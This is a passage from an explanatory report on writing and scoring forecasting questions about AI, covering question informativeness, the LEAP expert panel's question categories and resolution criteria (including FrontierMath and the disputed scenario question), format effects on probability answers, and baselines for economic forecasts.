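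To interpret that number, she compares it with the most she could learn, which is the answer to the ultimate question itself. The maximum is −p × ln(p) − (1 − p) × ln(1 − p), or 0.5004 when p is 20%. Event A has 16.6% of the maximum value, so she expects learning whether it happens to remove about a sixth of her uncertainty about the ultimate question. The table compares Event A with two other invented events.

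| Event | Chance of happening | Forecast if it happens | Forecast if it doesn't | Share of maximum value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25% | 50% | 10% | 16.6% |
| B: dramatic but unlikely | 1% | 90% | 19.3% | 2.3% |
| C: likely but weakly related | 50% | 25% | 15% | 1.6% |

In each row, the two possible forecasts average 20% when weighted by their chances. If they didn't, the forecaster would be contradicting herself, and the organizer should ask her to recheck her numbers.

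Event B would almost settle the matter, but she doesn't expect it to happen, so the question has little value to her. McCaslin and colleagues found that interviewees tended to suggest events like this. The question writers sometimes loosened the conditions to make an event more likely.

The team compared 13 of its questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 scored higher than every platform question. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the platform questions. The highest-scoring question, about large-scale deaths caused by AI and an ineffectual response, scored 6.3% of the maximum, compared with 0.28% for the best platform question.

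This is encouraging evidence for the method, but the test was small and fairly easy to pass. Only eight people rated the questions, and they made some of their forecasts in under a minute. Platforms don't choose questions for their bearing on extinction, so their popular questions were unlikely to score well. The scores also depend on people knowing what would change their minds. When the first questions resolve in 2030, researchers can check whether the forecasters change their forecasts as much as they said they would.

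McCaslin and colleagues use a related measure, the value of discrimination, for how much a question's answer is expected to reduce disagreement between two people. Suppose one forecaster is at 40% and another at 10%. An answer that moves them to 45% and 35% brings them closer together, and one that moves them to 60% and 10% drives them apart. The measure averages the reduction in disagreement across the possible answers, weighted by their likelihood. It is negative when the two expect to disagree more after learning the answer.

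All this takes a lot of labor. The team now recommends writing only one or two questions per interview and suggests that language models or paid crowds could help. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* also proposes letting a forecaster borrow someone else's tree and fill in her own probabilities. Murphy and colleagues describe the search for cruxes in LEAP as future work, so the organizers probably chose questions for the early waves more by judgment than by formula.

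### Balancing the set

Seventy questions all about benchmarks would make a poor set, even if each one were excellent. FRI sorts LEAP's questions into five categories, shown here with examples that fit each.

| Category | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The resources that drive AI progress | Electricity use, private investment, data center capacity |
| Capabilities | What AI systems can do | Scores on mathematics and programming benchmarks |
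| Adoption | How widely and intensively people use AI | Driverless taxi trips, working hours assisted by AI |
| Impacts | Effects on society | Employment by occupation, losses from cybercrime |
| Scenarios | Bundles of outcomes that describe a possible future | Slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030 |

The first four follow AI from investment to its effects on people's lives, so together they can help explain why a forecast was wrong. If employment in 2030 is higher than a panelist expected, she may have overestimated the technology itself or only how quickly companies would use it. Comparing her forecasts on capabilities and adoption with what happened would show which.

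Scenarios can be reused in other questions. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) described slow and rapid AI progress in its first wave and used such scenarios again in the ninth, when it asked panelists to forecast cybercrime under each. According to FRI, the median expert expected cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 to be $46 billion after slow progress and $70 billion after rapid progress.

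A question set also needs a range of resolution dates. The earliest questions resolved at the end of 2025 and others run to 2040 or beyond, often with several dates in one question. Capability questions can become outdated long before they resolve. In the fourth wave, the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

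One remedy is to ask when AI will reach a level instead of what level it will reach by a fixed date, so that fast progress brings the answer sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) did this in the eighth wave with a measure from METR, an organization that tests AI models. Panelists forecast when a model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median forecast was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public.

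FRI also divides its questions into recurring ones, which it plans to repeat yearly, and one-off ones, which can respond to a new model or a policy debate. A recurring question shows how views change, but it takes the place of a new question each time it's asked. Its wording also becomes hard to alter, because if the wording and the answers both change, the organizers can't tell how much of the difference comes from the panelists' views. Murphy and colleagues rightly count the chance to improve questions before asking them again as an advantage of a long-running panel, but it's safer to test recurring questions thoroughly before the first use.

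### Themes for successive waves

Each LEAP wave has a theme, from general AI progress in the first to the benefits of AI in the tenth. FRI devoted the fourth to AI research and development because some experts believe AI systems that improve AI could cause an explosion in capabilities. The next three covered security and geopolitics, economic effects, and robotics.

A theme can draw on several categories. The fourth wave, for example, included the capacity of large data centers (an input), LiveCodeBench Pro scores (a capability) and junior hiring (an impact). A theme lets panelists think about connected subjects together and lets FRI publish a report with a clear topic, but it may also influence the answers. Someone who has just spent half an hour imagining disasters may give a gloomier forecast of cybercrime than in a wave about economic growth. FRI followed the ninth wave, on catastrophic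 risks, with the one on benefits, which gives readers both sides but doesn't remove the effect within each wave.

FRI's original plans also mentioned AI safety as a future topic. None of the first ten waves was devoted to safety research, although the ninth came close to the subject.

AI Digest's survey is much narrower. It runs once a year, and its questions lean toward the automation of AI research, a subject to which LEAP gave one wave in ten. That focus makes sense for people who think such automation will determine everything else, but an economist who expects slow adoption to limit AI's effects would find few questions that could prove her right.

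### Generating questions automatically

Bosse and colleagues show that producing questions in bulk now takes little human labor. They gave their system 2,500 pieces of text, mostly news articles, along with explanations of revenue forecasts for large US companies. AI agents with web access read each text and proposed one to seven rough questions. Other agents added exact resolution criteria, producing 14,073 questions.

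Another set of agents then checked the questions. To be kept, a question needed the top rating for overall quality, clarity, and whether another AI agent could resolve it. After these checks and the removal of duplicates, 1,499 questions remained, or about 11%. Generating them took less than a week.

The questions were of good quality. The team hand-checked a sample of 100 and estimated that about 4% of the questions would need canceling, compared with roughly 8% on Metaculus. Outside forecasters rated 149 of the questions a little more harshly, accepting about three-quarters, calling 17% trivial or uninteresting, and rejecting 8% as flawed.

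At LEAP's pace, 1,499 questions would last more than 20 years. The main constraint on a standing panel is its members' time rather than the supply of questions, so a program that writes thousands of questions doesn't remove it. The filters may be more useful to a panel than the generator, because organizers could use them to screen their own drafts before experts see them.

The starting texts also determine what the questions are about. Regulation was the largest of the 12 topic groups in the finished set, and none of the groups was about AI. Many questions were about whether an institution would carry out an announced plan within about three months, and the answer was almost always no. An organizer who wanted questions about AI could start from technical papers and company announcements, but she would still need to decide which ones matter.

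Automation may also help find informative questions. For 500 of the questions, Bosse and colleagues had an AI agent write three to five subquestions whose answers should bear on the main one. An AI forecaster given forecasts and research on these subquestions had an average error score of 0.132, compared with 0.141 without them. The improvement is modest and the questions were short-range, so it's unclear whether the approach would work for questions about the 2040s.

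### How the choice of questions shapes the results

Question writers tend to choose subjects with good data over subjects without it. LEAP's investment question uses a published series on private investment in AI, which was $130 billion in 2024. The series leaves out companies' internal research, government funding and data center construction. The median forecast of $260 billion for 2030 therefore covers only the part of AI spending that the series tracks, and a reader who takes it for the total will be badly misled. FRI measures the spread of AI in science by the share of papers with AI-related keywords in their abstracts, which shows how often scientists mention AI but not whether it helped them discover anything.

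Forecasting platforms seem to have a similar gap. McCaslin and colleagues found that 20% of their interview-based questions were about alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), compared with 12% of the platforms' AI questions. The figures for harms caused by AI were 20% and 7%. But the team found its interviewees through its funders and own contacts, and 13 of the 21 experts put the risk of extinction above 10%, so a different group would have suggested different questions.

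The organizers' views also affect the informativeness scores, because the organizers choose the ultimate question. An event that would greatly change a forecaster's estimate of extinction risk may have no effect on her wage forecast. If the ultimate question had been whether AI would double economic growth by 2040, the same 75 questions would have been ranked differently.

Even the choice of dates can change a finding. The public gave higher forecasts than the experts for AI-discovered drugs' share of drug sales in 2027, but lower ones for 2040. If FRI had asked only about 2027, the public would have looked more optimistic than the experts about AI in medicine. The choice of dates also affects FRI's finding that the public predicted less progress than experts in 71% of 68 comparable forecasts. FRI counted each date and quantile separately, so the 68 forecasts came from only 14 questions,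 with nine from the drug question and six from the question on driverless taxis. The general pattern may well hold, but the percentage would change with a different mix of questions.

Organizers can also influence answers through the options they offer. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that LEAP gave panelists only three scenarios for progress by 2030. In the slowest, AI could write literature reviews at the level of a capable PhD student and handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours. Panelists who expected less than that in 2025 had to choose "slow", the same answer as those who expected exactly that. The question was supposed to record what people believed at the time, and a fourth, slower scenario would have recorded it better, even though AI has since advanced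 enough to make that scenario look much less likely.

Organizers' views about what matters will inevitably affect which questions they choose, but they could make that influence easier to see by publishing the ideas they rejected, with a reason for each. They could also let people who expect very little from AI and people who expect a great deal each choose a few questions in every wave, so that both sides can include questions they think the other will forecast wrongly.

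## Writing questions that can be settled later

An organizer has to word each question so that two strangers who read it after the deadline would settle it the same way. A question that fails this test can look fine until years later, when its data source has stopped publishing or changed its methods, or when the organizer discovers that her panelists interpreted the question differently.

### The FrontierMath question

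In LEAP's first wave, FRI asked panelists to forecast the highest percentage accuracy that an AI model would achieve on FrontierMath by January 1 of 2026, 2028 and 2031. Panelists gave three quantiles for each date. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's benchmark of original, unpublished problems that typically take expert mathematicians hours or days.

The question is about the highest score reached by each date, so nobody has to decide which model counts. The exact dates also prevent misreadings. FRI's summaries describe the last date as "by 2030", which some readers will take to mean the start of that year, twelve months too early.

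Murphy and colleagues reprint the background that panelists saw. It included a baseline of 19%, which Epoch AI had reported for OpenAI's o4-mini model as of April 16, 2025. Without that figure, some of the disagreement between panelists would have reflected only who had checked the scores recently. FRI also gave an earlier model's scores on each of the three difficulty tiers, which work out to about 9% overall, so a panelist who compared the two models could see how fast scores were rising.

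Baselines also need checking. For another question in the same wave, FRI gave panelists a table that listed 4,530,000 blue-collar jobs in May 2024, when the correct total was 4,178,000. The incorrect total was 11% higher than the previous year's 4,069,200, but the growth rate printed underneath was 2.67%, which was correct.

The rest of the FrontierMath text deals with things that could go wrong before the deadline.

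| Clause | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| Only Tiers 1 to 3 count, not the harder Tier 4 that Epoch AI was adding | New, harder problems pulling the score down |
| Epoch AI's reported score decides, and FRI staff confirm it | A lab announcing a higher score from a test it ran itself |
| If Epoch AI has no credible report, FRI consults at least three evaluation experts from outside LEAP | A question with no answer, or panelists ruling on their own forecasts |
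| If the problems change, FRI pays for a test on the April 2025 version | Scoring forecasts about one set of problems on another |
| If nobody reports a score in the final year, for example because models have passed 90%, FRI consults the outside experts | An old score standing in for a current one |
| If contaminated training data substantially raised a score, FRI may adjust or reject it | A model scoring well by remembering the answers |

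Naming Epoch AI matters because the score depends on how the tester runs the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes the current settings. The model can run Python code, and it must submit an answer once it has used 660,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). A lab that allowed ten times as many tokens might well get a higher score from the same model. LEAP's question doesn't fix these settings, so the score could rise without any change in the models if Epoch AI raises its limits.

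The contamination clause covers a real possibility, since OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to some of the problems, but it is the loosest clause in the question. FRI "may" act if contamination "substantially" raised a score, but the question has no threshold or method of adjustment, so two careful people could arrive at different scores from the same evidence.

### What happened when the benchmark changed

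Within about a year, FRI needed its clause about changed problems. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. On June 12, Epoch AI released a new version that corrected 123 of the original 300 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and removed another five, changing 43% in total.

The first deadline had already passed, but the clause still applies to the 2028 and 2031 forecasts. Taken literally, it requires FRI to commission a test on the April 2025 problems, errors included. That keeps the question the same as the one panelists answered, but the result could be misleading. If the answer key is wrong for a third of the problems, a system that solved every problem correctly would score only about 67%. The median expert forecast 75% for the last deadline, so the experts would look too optimistic even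 though the system had made no mistakes.

The clause treats every change to the test alike. It would have been better for the organizers to use the corrected version when the developer fixes errors, since that version is closer to what forecasters had in mind, and to go back to the original when the developer adds or swaps problems in a way that makes the test harder or easier.

### Sources, periods and defaults

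Other LEAP questions have similar gaps. FRI's count of scientific papers with AI-related keywords follows a 2024 study. If nobody publishes an update by the end of January 2031, FRI will repeat the study or pay someone else to. But Murphy and colleagues note that the keyword list isn't public, so a repeat might count different words. An organizer who plans to reproduce a study should ask its authors for the necessary materials before sending out the question.

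The question on driverless taxis asks for their share of US ride-hailing trips "in the years 2027 and 2030". That could mean their share of the whole year's trips or their share at the end of the year. If the share rose steadily from 10% to 30% during 2030, the whole-year figure would be about 20% and the December figure about 30%. The difference would be small if the share rose slowly.

LEAP's question about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematics problems with a $1 million prize for each, defines a vague term well. Panelists gave the probability that AI would solve or "substantially assist" in solving one. Assistance counts as substantial if most of a panel of five specialists agree that the AI-assisted part is original, important and probably impossible without AI. The question resolves "no" unless the Clay Mathematics Institute, which set the prizes, reports a solution.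 However, the criteria don't specify how long FRI should wait for the Institute, so if someone publishes a correct proof just before a deadline and the Institute takes a year to accept it, it's unclear whether the proof came in time.

A question about when AI will first pass some mark can also be settled by luck if many systems get many attempts. In the fifth wave, FRI asked when an AI system would beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench, its test of forecasting accuracy. Good Judgment quotes a panelist who pointed out that FRI tests several systems every two weeks, so one will eventually pass by chance. Suppose each round has a 5% chance that a system that isn't good enough passes by luck. Over 26 rounds, or one year, the chance of at least one lucky pass is 1 − 0.95²⁶, or 74%. Requiring a pass in two successive rounds would cut it to about 6%, if luck is independent from round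 to round.

Good Judgment's main complaint was that FRI's blog post called superforecasters the most bullish group, with a median date of 2028, but mentioned only briefly that people debate the milestone's significance. The full report explained the panelists' doubts, including that many of the questions involve weather, sports or financial data, which suit AI. Good Judgment has an interest here because it sells superforecasters' services, but the complaint is fair. Panelists can expect AI to pass a test soon partly because they think it is a poor test.

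### Probabilities, quantiles and single numbers

A probability works well for an event that either happens or doesn't, such as AI solving a Millennium Prize Problem, but poorly for a quantity that can take many values. If FRI had asked only whether the best FrontierMath score would pass 50%, a panelist who expected a score of 51% and one who expected 95% could have given much the same answer.

Quantiles work better for quantities, but they take more effort: the FrontierMath question needed nine numbers from each person. LEAP also usually asks only for the 25%, 50% and 75% points, which reveal little about extreme outcomes. FRI reported that 23% of experts expected models to reach at least 90% on FrontierMath by the last deadline. That is the share of experts whose own median forecast was at least 90%, not the chance of such a score. It leaves out an expert who thought the chance was 40%.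 An organizer should ask directly for the chance of an extreme outcome if they want to know it.

Single-number forecasts are best kept for questions that cover a long list of items. The question about seven cognitive limitations asked for one number for each, which kept the survey short. Asking for three quantiles for each would have required 21 numbers. However, a single number conveys no uncertainty, and panelists may not know whether to give their mean, median or most likely value. These can differ widely, as the dispute over LEAP's scenario question shows.

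For events without a fixed date, the organizer must also choose whether the question names a year or a probability. She can ask how likely the event is by 2035, or by what year it has a 50% chance of happening. A forecaster with consistent beliefs would give equivalent answers either way. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), from the first of Katja Grace's surveys, tested both forms on AI experts. Some gave probabilities for 10, 25 and 50 years ahead, and others gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. The form affected the answers to every prediction question in the survey, and Grace's team averaged across the two forms. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public, also gave each respondent one form or the other.

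Averaging is a reasonable compromise, but it doesn't show which form gives better forecasts. A standing panel should at least keep the same form each time it repeats a question.

### The classroom question

FRI had to drop the question about school lessons from LEAP's third wave. It asked what percentage of weekly instructional hours US school students would spend, on average, using AI-powered tutoring or teaching tools. Murphy and colleagues explain that forecasters read it in opposing ways.

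A question about the share of lesson time students spend with an AI tutor can be read in more than one way. Suppose students have 30 hours of lessons a week, and one student in ten uses an AI tutor for six of them. The average share is 2% across all students, but 20% across those who use a tutor. Two panelists who agreed completely about the future of schools could therefore give answers ten times apart, and the median would mean very little. It's also unclear whether a lesson counts if only the teacher uses the tool.

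Murphy and colleagues say this kind of confusion can survive extensive vetting. That's plausible, because people who have spent weeks on a question know what they meant by it and stop noticing other readings. A better check is to show the draft to a few people who resemble the panelists, ask them to explain it in their own words, and have them work out the answer for an invented case like the one above. Fixing the question and asking it again won't recover FRI's 2025 forecasts.

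### The dispute over the scenario question

A question from the first wave caused more argument. Panelists read long descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. FRI then asked them what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. It plans to settle the question by asking the panel in December 2030.

The average expert's answer was 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow. FRI at first reported these figures as probabilities. The original paper said that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world would most closely match the rapid scenario. The original text of *Introducing LEAP*, FRI's announcement, left out the closest-match wording and gave a 23% chance of the rapid scenario itself.

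Yarrow Bouchard, who had also criticized the choice of scenarios, objected to both steps. FRI quickly accepted that it should have said "best matching". Bouchard's other objection was more serious, because the panelists had forecast shares of a vote, not probabilities. Someone who expects 30% of the panel to choose "slow" should answer 30% whether they are 51% or 99% sure of it. Bouchard compared this with a forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote. The candidate's chance of winning might be 70% or 90%, but it is almost certainly not 55%.

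A blogger who writes as titotal took up the argument and distinguished three questions that are easy to confuse:

- How likely is rapid progress?
- How likely is the panel to choose "rapid" more often than any other answer?
- What share of the panel will choose "rapid"?

FRI asked for the share, but a footnote in the paper described the question as being about the panel's most common answer, and the main text reported the results as if FRI had asked how likely rapid progress was. titotal argued that if the researchers could mix these up, many panelists probably did too, and at least one superforecaster on the panel admitted to it. The instructions probably added to the confusion, because they asked for a forecast of other people's choices and then told panelists to "select which scenario, in sum, you feel best represents your views".

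The three questions have different answers even for a perfectly logical forecaster. In titotal's example, a forecaster gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She expects the panel to recognize it 90% of the time if it happens, and to announce it wrongly 20% of the time if it doesn't. Her probability that the panel will say "rapid" is therefore 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36%.

A forecaster's best estimate of the share of panelists who will say "rapid" also depends on the scoring rule, and it may differ from her own probability of rapid progress. Suppose she sees a 25% chance of rapid progress, in which case 80% of panelists will say "rapid", and a 75% chance of something slower, in which case 10% will. Under squared error, which penalizes the square of the miss, her best answer is the average of the two shares weighted by their chances, or 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 10% = 27.5%, even though she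 doesn't expect to see that share in either case. Under absolute error, which penalizes the size of the miss, her best answer is the median, which is 10%.

The answer of 27.5% is close to 25% only because of the numbers chosen. The three invented forecasters in the table have very different views of AI, but they should all answer 27.5% under squared error, the scoring rule LEAP uses for single-number questions.

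| Chance of rapid progress | Share saying "rapid" if it happens | Share saying "rapid" if it doesn't | Best answer, squared error | Best answer, absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 75% | 25% | 27.5% | 25% |
| 25% | 80% | 10% | 27.5% | 10% |
| 75% | 35% | 5% | 27.5% | 35% |

FRI's researchers chose this design because they wanted a question they could score, even though people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true. They also trusted the panel as a whole more than any one member. One of them gave the example of a panelist who will say "rapid" whatever happens. Organizers can get around his stubbornness by asking him what his peers will say and rewarding him for being right. The researchers also said the mistake had little effect on the paper's results, since each of the five main findings rested on several pieces of evidence.

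The last point is fair, as this was one question among 18. It's also reasonable to want to score answers, but FRI could have done that without giving up the direct question. In the same wave, it asked panelists for their own probabilities that AI would reach each level of the Technological Richter Scale. It told them it would never resolve the question and offered prizes for the best rationales instead. It could have done the same here and asked about the panel's vote separately, since a single answer can't separate a panelist's view of AI from her view of the other panelists. titotal suggested roughly this, with one question about the panelist's own probabilities and at least one more about how the panel will vote.

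By early December 2025, FRI had corrected the paper and the announcement. *Introducing LEAP* now reports that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will say the world most closely mirrors the rapid scenario. The new wording describes the question accurately, but nobody can tell which of the three questions each panelist was answering, so the 23% is weak evidence of how likely experts thought rapid progress was.

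### Do three scenarios cover enough?

One of the paper's authors replied to Bouchard's objection that even the slowest scenario assumed too much progress. He argued that the phrase "best matching" solves the problem, because a world with less progress than the slow scenario still resembles it more than the other two. The same applies to a world with more progress than the rapid scenario. He added that the question wasn't meant to capture extreme possibilities, that other questions in the survey covered a wider range, and that more scenarios would have lengthened an already long survey. Some people had even told FRI that AI had already reached the slow scenario.

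The reply shows that every panelist had a valid answer to give, but not that the answers are informative. "Slow" covers everything from no progress to about halfway to the moderate scenario. Bouchard also worried about anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to drift toward figures or examples they have just seen. Calling a demanding scenario "slow" may lead panelists to treat that much progress as the least they should expect. Testing for this effect would require comparing answers to this version with answers to a differently worded one.

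Each scenario also combines abilities that may not arrive together. If AI outperforms every freelance programmer in 2030 but robots still can't wash dishes without help, the world will match the rapid scenario in software and the slow one in housework. FRI anticipated this and asked panelists to choose the best match overall. But people will weigh the parts differently, so the 2030 vote may partly reflect whether panelists care more about software or robots.

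### How the format can change the answer

The format in which people give a probability can change their answer. FRI found an extreme case in a survey of the public that it ran alongside the XPT, its 2022 tournament on threats to humanity. When people gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median was 5%. When they gave it as odds of "1 in X", the median was 1 in 15 million, which is lower by a factor of 750,000.

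People who answered in odds also saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning and a 1 in 10 million chance that a newborn will become US president. Either the odds format or the examples could have lowered their answers. Readers commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* proposed separating the two, for instance by showing people the same rare events as percentages.

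An FRI employee, replying in a personal capacity, said the size of the effect had surprised the team. He expected it to be smaller among the tournament's own participants, since most of the experts already had considered views on the subject and superforecasters are more used to probabilities. That is plausible, but as another reader replied, an effect could be a thousand times smaller and still be enormous. The tournament's median expert gave a 6% chance of extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster 1%. A sixfold format effect would be as large as the gap between the two groups.

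Small changes in wording can matter a lot even when no tiny probabilities are involved. In three surveys, Grace's team asked when machines would be able to do all human tasks better and more cheaply than people, and when they could do the same for all occupations. The median dates for a 50% chance were consistently more than sixty years later for occupations, even though an occupation seems to be just a set of tasks. The team couldn't explain the gap. Wording wasn't the only difference, since respondents considered several particular jobs before they were asked about all occupations.

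A standing panel is a good place to test for such effects. The organizers can randomly give half the members one wording and half another, and use everyone's earlier answers to check that the halves started out alike. LEAP's 1,400 members of the public are enough to detect fairly small effects, though a test on its 60 superforecasters would detect only large ones.

### A checklist before launch

- Write the sentence that will announce the result, with a made-up number in it. If the question wouldn't justify that sentence, change one or the other.
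- Ask a few people from each group on the panel to explain the question in their own words and to work out the answer for an invented case.
- Give exact dates, and state whether a figure covers a whole year or only the end of it.
- Name the source, save the current version of its data or test, and obtain anything needed to reproduce it.
- Recalculate every baseline from the original figures.
- Name the outside experts, or the kind of expert, who will decide if the source fails. State how many must agree and how long they will wait for late evidence.
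- Write separate rules for a source that corrects its errors and for one that makes its test harder or easier.
- Replace words like "substantial" with a number or a vote.
- If many systems will attempt the same test, require more than one pass.
- Ask for probabilities of events and quantiles of quantities. Where the question is about other people's opinions, ask for the panelist's own view as well.
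- Include an option for no progress since the survey date and one for more progress than the fastest scenario describes.
- Have two people who didn't write the question settle it for several imagined futures, including one in which the source has closed. If they disagree, rewrite it.

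## Asking about economic effects

A benchmark score is available as soon as someone runs the test, and it measures the AI system directly. Economic figures are published late, then revised, and they depend on many things besides AI.

### Why economic questions are harder

Official data can lag by a year or two, so a question about the start of 2030 may not resolve until 2032. When Karger and colleagues began their survey of economists and others in October 2025, the baselines they supplied for household income and the richest tenth's share of wealth were from 2023.

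Agencies also revise figures after publishing them, sometimes for years. The survey's question on GDP (gross domestic product, the value of everything a country produces) specifies the database for resolving it but not which release. If an early estimate puts growth at 2.4% and a later one puts it at 2.7%, two forecasters who gave those numbers could each claim to be right.

Even a settled figure can have several explanations, as with the junior hiring rate. In LEAP's fourth wave, the median expert expected valuation per employee at top AI companies to rise from $14.2 million in 2025 to $20 million by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute found that some panelists attributed high valuations to a bubble, while others expected AI agents to bring in more revenue without more staff. Layoffs would also raise valuation per employee.

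No agency publishes the number of jobs that AI has created or destroyed, so researchers estimate it, and they disagree. Karger and colleagues cite a US study by Erik Brynjolfsson's team, which found a 13% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found a similar fall in Denmark, but it was unrelated to which firms had adopted generative AI. If a panel forecast how many young workers AI would displace, the answer could depend on whose method the organizer chose.

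Private data can shorten the wait. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) uses records from a sample of firms whose payrolls ADP runs to index employment by workers' age and their occupation's exposure to AI. Such an index is more relevant to AI's effects than total employment, but the firms may not be typical of the economy, and researchers have to decide which occupations count as exposed.

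### Jobs and investment in LEAP

LEAP's first wave included an occupational employment index, which follows the number of US jobs in different types of work. Such a question can resolve without anyone deciding whether AI caused a change. But the forecasts then reflect everything that affects employment, including recessions, immigration and retirement, so an expert may predict fewer jobs for reasons other than AI.

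Labels like "blue-collar" can also mislead. The correct LEAP baseline for blue-collar jobs in May 2024 was about 4.2 million. Karger and colleagues counted 21.6 million employees in "skilled trade and industrial" occupations in January 2024, so LEAP's index seems to cover only some of these jobs. Karger and colleagues also group workers by industry rather than occupation, so a cleaner on a bank's staff counts as "business and analytical" and a software engineer at a carmaker counts as industrial. Anyone comparing forecasts from the two surveys would need to read the definitions first.

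The median expert forecast $260 billion of private AI investment in 2030, a figure that covers only the deals its data series tracks. By comparison, Karger and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that five technology companies made $448 billion of capital investments in 2025.

Another weakness of this question is its data source. Murphy and colleagues quote a warning from Our World in Data, which publishes the series, that the original source doesn't fully disclose what it includes. If the source starts counting another type of deal without announcing it, investment will appear to jump, and FRI may be unable to recalculate the figure on the old basis. Total capital spending, taken from the accounts of a fixed list of companies, would be easier to check.

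### The work-hours baseline

LEAP panelists also forecast the percentage of US work hours in which people use generative AI. The prediction-market page *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?* reproduces the question's wording. The answer will come from a future edition of a Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis study, or from a similar study that an FRI-appointed expert panel selects. The median expert forecast was 4% for 2025, 8% for 2027 and 18% for 2030.

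Bick and Blandin ask people how many hours they work, on how many days they use generative AI, and for how long on those days. Someone who works five eight-hour days and uses AI for an hour on two of them uses it for 2 of 40 hours, or 5%. This percentage measures how much people use AI, not how much they benefit from it. In one version of the study, they estimate that AI assists between 1% and 5% of work hours and that users' time savings equal 1.4% of all work hours.

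FRI showed LEAP's panelists a baseline of 2%, based on an early version of the study. A later version gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6% for November 2024, and Murphy and colleagues used its midpoint, 4.1%, in their report. Karger and colleagues used a version with a range of 1.3% to 5.4% (midpoint 3.35%). The choice of baseline greatly affects how dramatic the same forecast sounds.

| Baseline for late 2024 | Where it appears | The 18% forecast as a multiple |
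|---|---|---|
| 2% | LEAP survey | 9 times |
| 3.35% | Karger and colleagues' survey | 5.4 times |
| 4.1% | LEAP report | 4.4 times |

FRI's early summary of the results said "9 times", but its report says roughly four times and explains the change in a footnote. The report still compares the experts' cautious forecast, a 75% chance of at least 9% by 2030, with the old 2%, which makes the increase more than fourfold. The forecast is only slightly more than double 4.1%.

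Changing the baseline in the report can't change what panelists had in mind when they answered. A panelist who was thinking "nine times today's level" would have answered 37% if she had seen the revised baseline of 4.1%. One who expected a rise of 16 percentage points would have answered about 20%, and one who pictured offices in 2030 and ignored the baseline would still have answered 18%. The forecast for 2025 suggests that the baseline influenced many of them. Their median of 4% was double the figure they had seen but slightly below the revised estimate for the year before.

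Anchoring could explain this, but panelists may also have been using the baseline sensibly, since being told that the current level is 2% is relevant to a forecast. A wrong baseline therefore misleads even careful forecasters.

Comparing the two surveys gives a little evidence of how strongly the baselines anchored answers. Karger and colleagues' economists saw a higher baseline for work hours than LEAP's panelists did, but their forecast for 2030 was lower, at 10.1%, or about 56% of LEAP's. For AI's share of US electricity use, where both surveys gave a baseline of 1%, the economists forecast 4% and LEAP's panelists 7%, a ratio of about 57%. If the higher baseline had pulled answers up strongly, the gap on work hours should have been smaller than the gap on electricity. The two groups differ in other ways, so this doesn't rule out anchoring, but who answered seems to have mattered more than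 which baseline they saw.

### How to handle a revised source

The revision will matter again when FRI scores the forecasts. Suppose the study reports 24% for 2030. A panelist's forecast of 18% would then look too low. The revision roughly doubled the estimate for 2024, from 2% to 4.1%. If the original method's estimate for 2030 would have been lower by the same proportion, it would have been 11.7%, and the same forecast would have looked too high.

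LEAP's wording refers to whatever a future edition estimates, so the 24% would count. That's a workable rule, but it partly tests whether panelists can predict changes in survey methods. It would be better to settle these points before the survey:

- Say which release decides the answer, such as the latest figure available 18 months after the date in question.
- Give the baseline as a range if the source does, with the name and date of the version.
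- If the source changes while the survey is open, tell everyone and let them revise their answers.
- If it changes afterward, keep the original forecasts, and score them on both the old and new basis where the data allow it.
- When repeating the question, show the new baseline and record which one each panelist saw, so that a jump in forecasts isn't mistaken for a change of mind about AI.

An organizer with a large panel could also randomly assign panelists to the old or new baseline to measure how much the baseline affects their answers.

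### The 2026 survey of economic forecasts

Karger and colleagues designed their survey to find out how far economic forecasts depend on forecasts of AI. Besides the 69 economists, their final sample had 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. They paid experts $100 an hour and offered prizes for the best rationales, but not for accuracy. They collected answers between October 2025 and February 2026, and the Chicago Fed published the survey as a working paper in March 2026.

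Respondents read descriptions, much like LEAP's, of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all freelance software jobs that take a person up to five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere a person can. In the rapid one, it outperforms people at most mental and physical tasks, writes prizewinning novels, and controls robots that can work in any home. AI counts as able to do something only if it can do it as cheaply and reliably as a human professional.

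The scenarios describe what AI can do, not how widely people use it. Respondents could therefore expect rapid AI progress and still forecast little economic change because of regulation or slow adoption.

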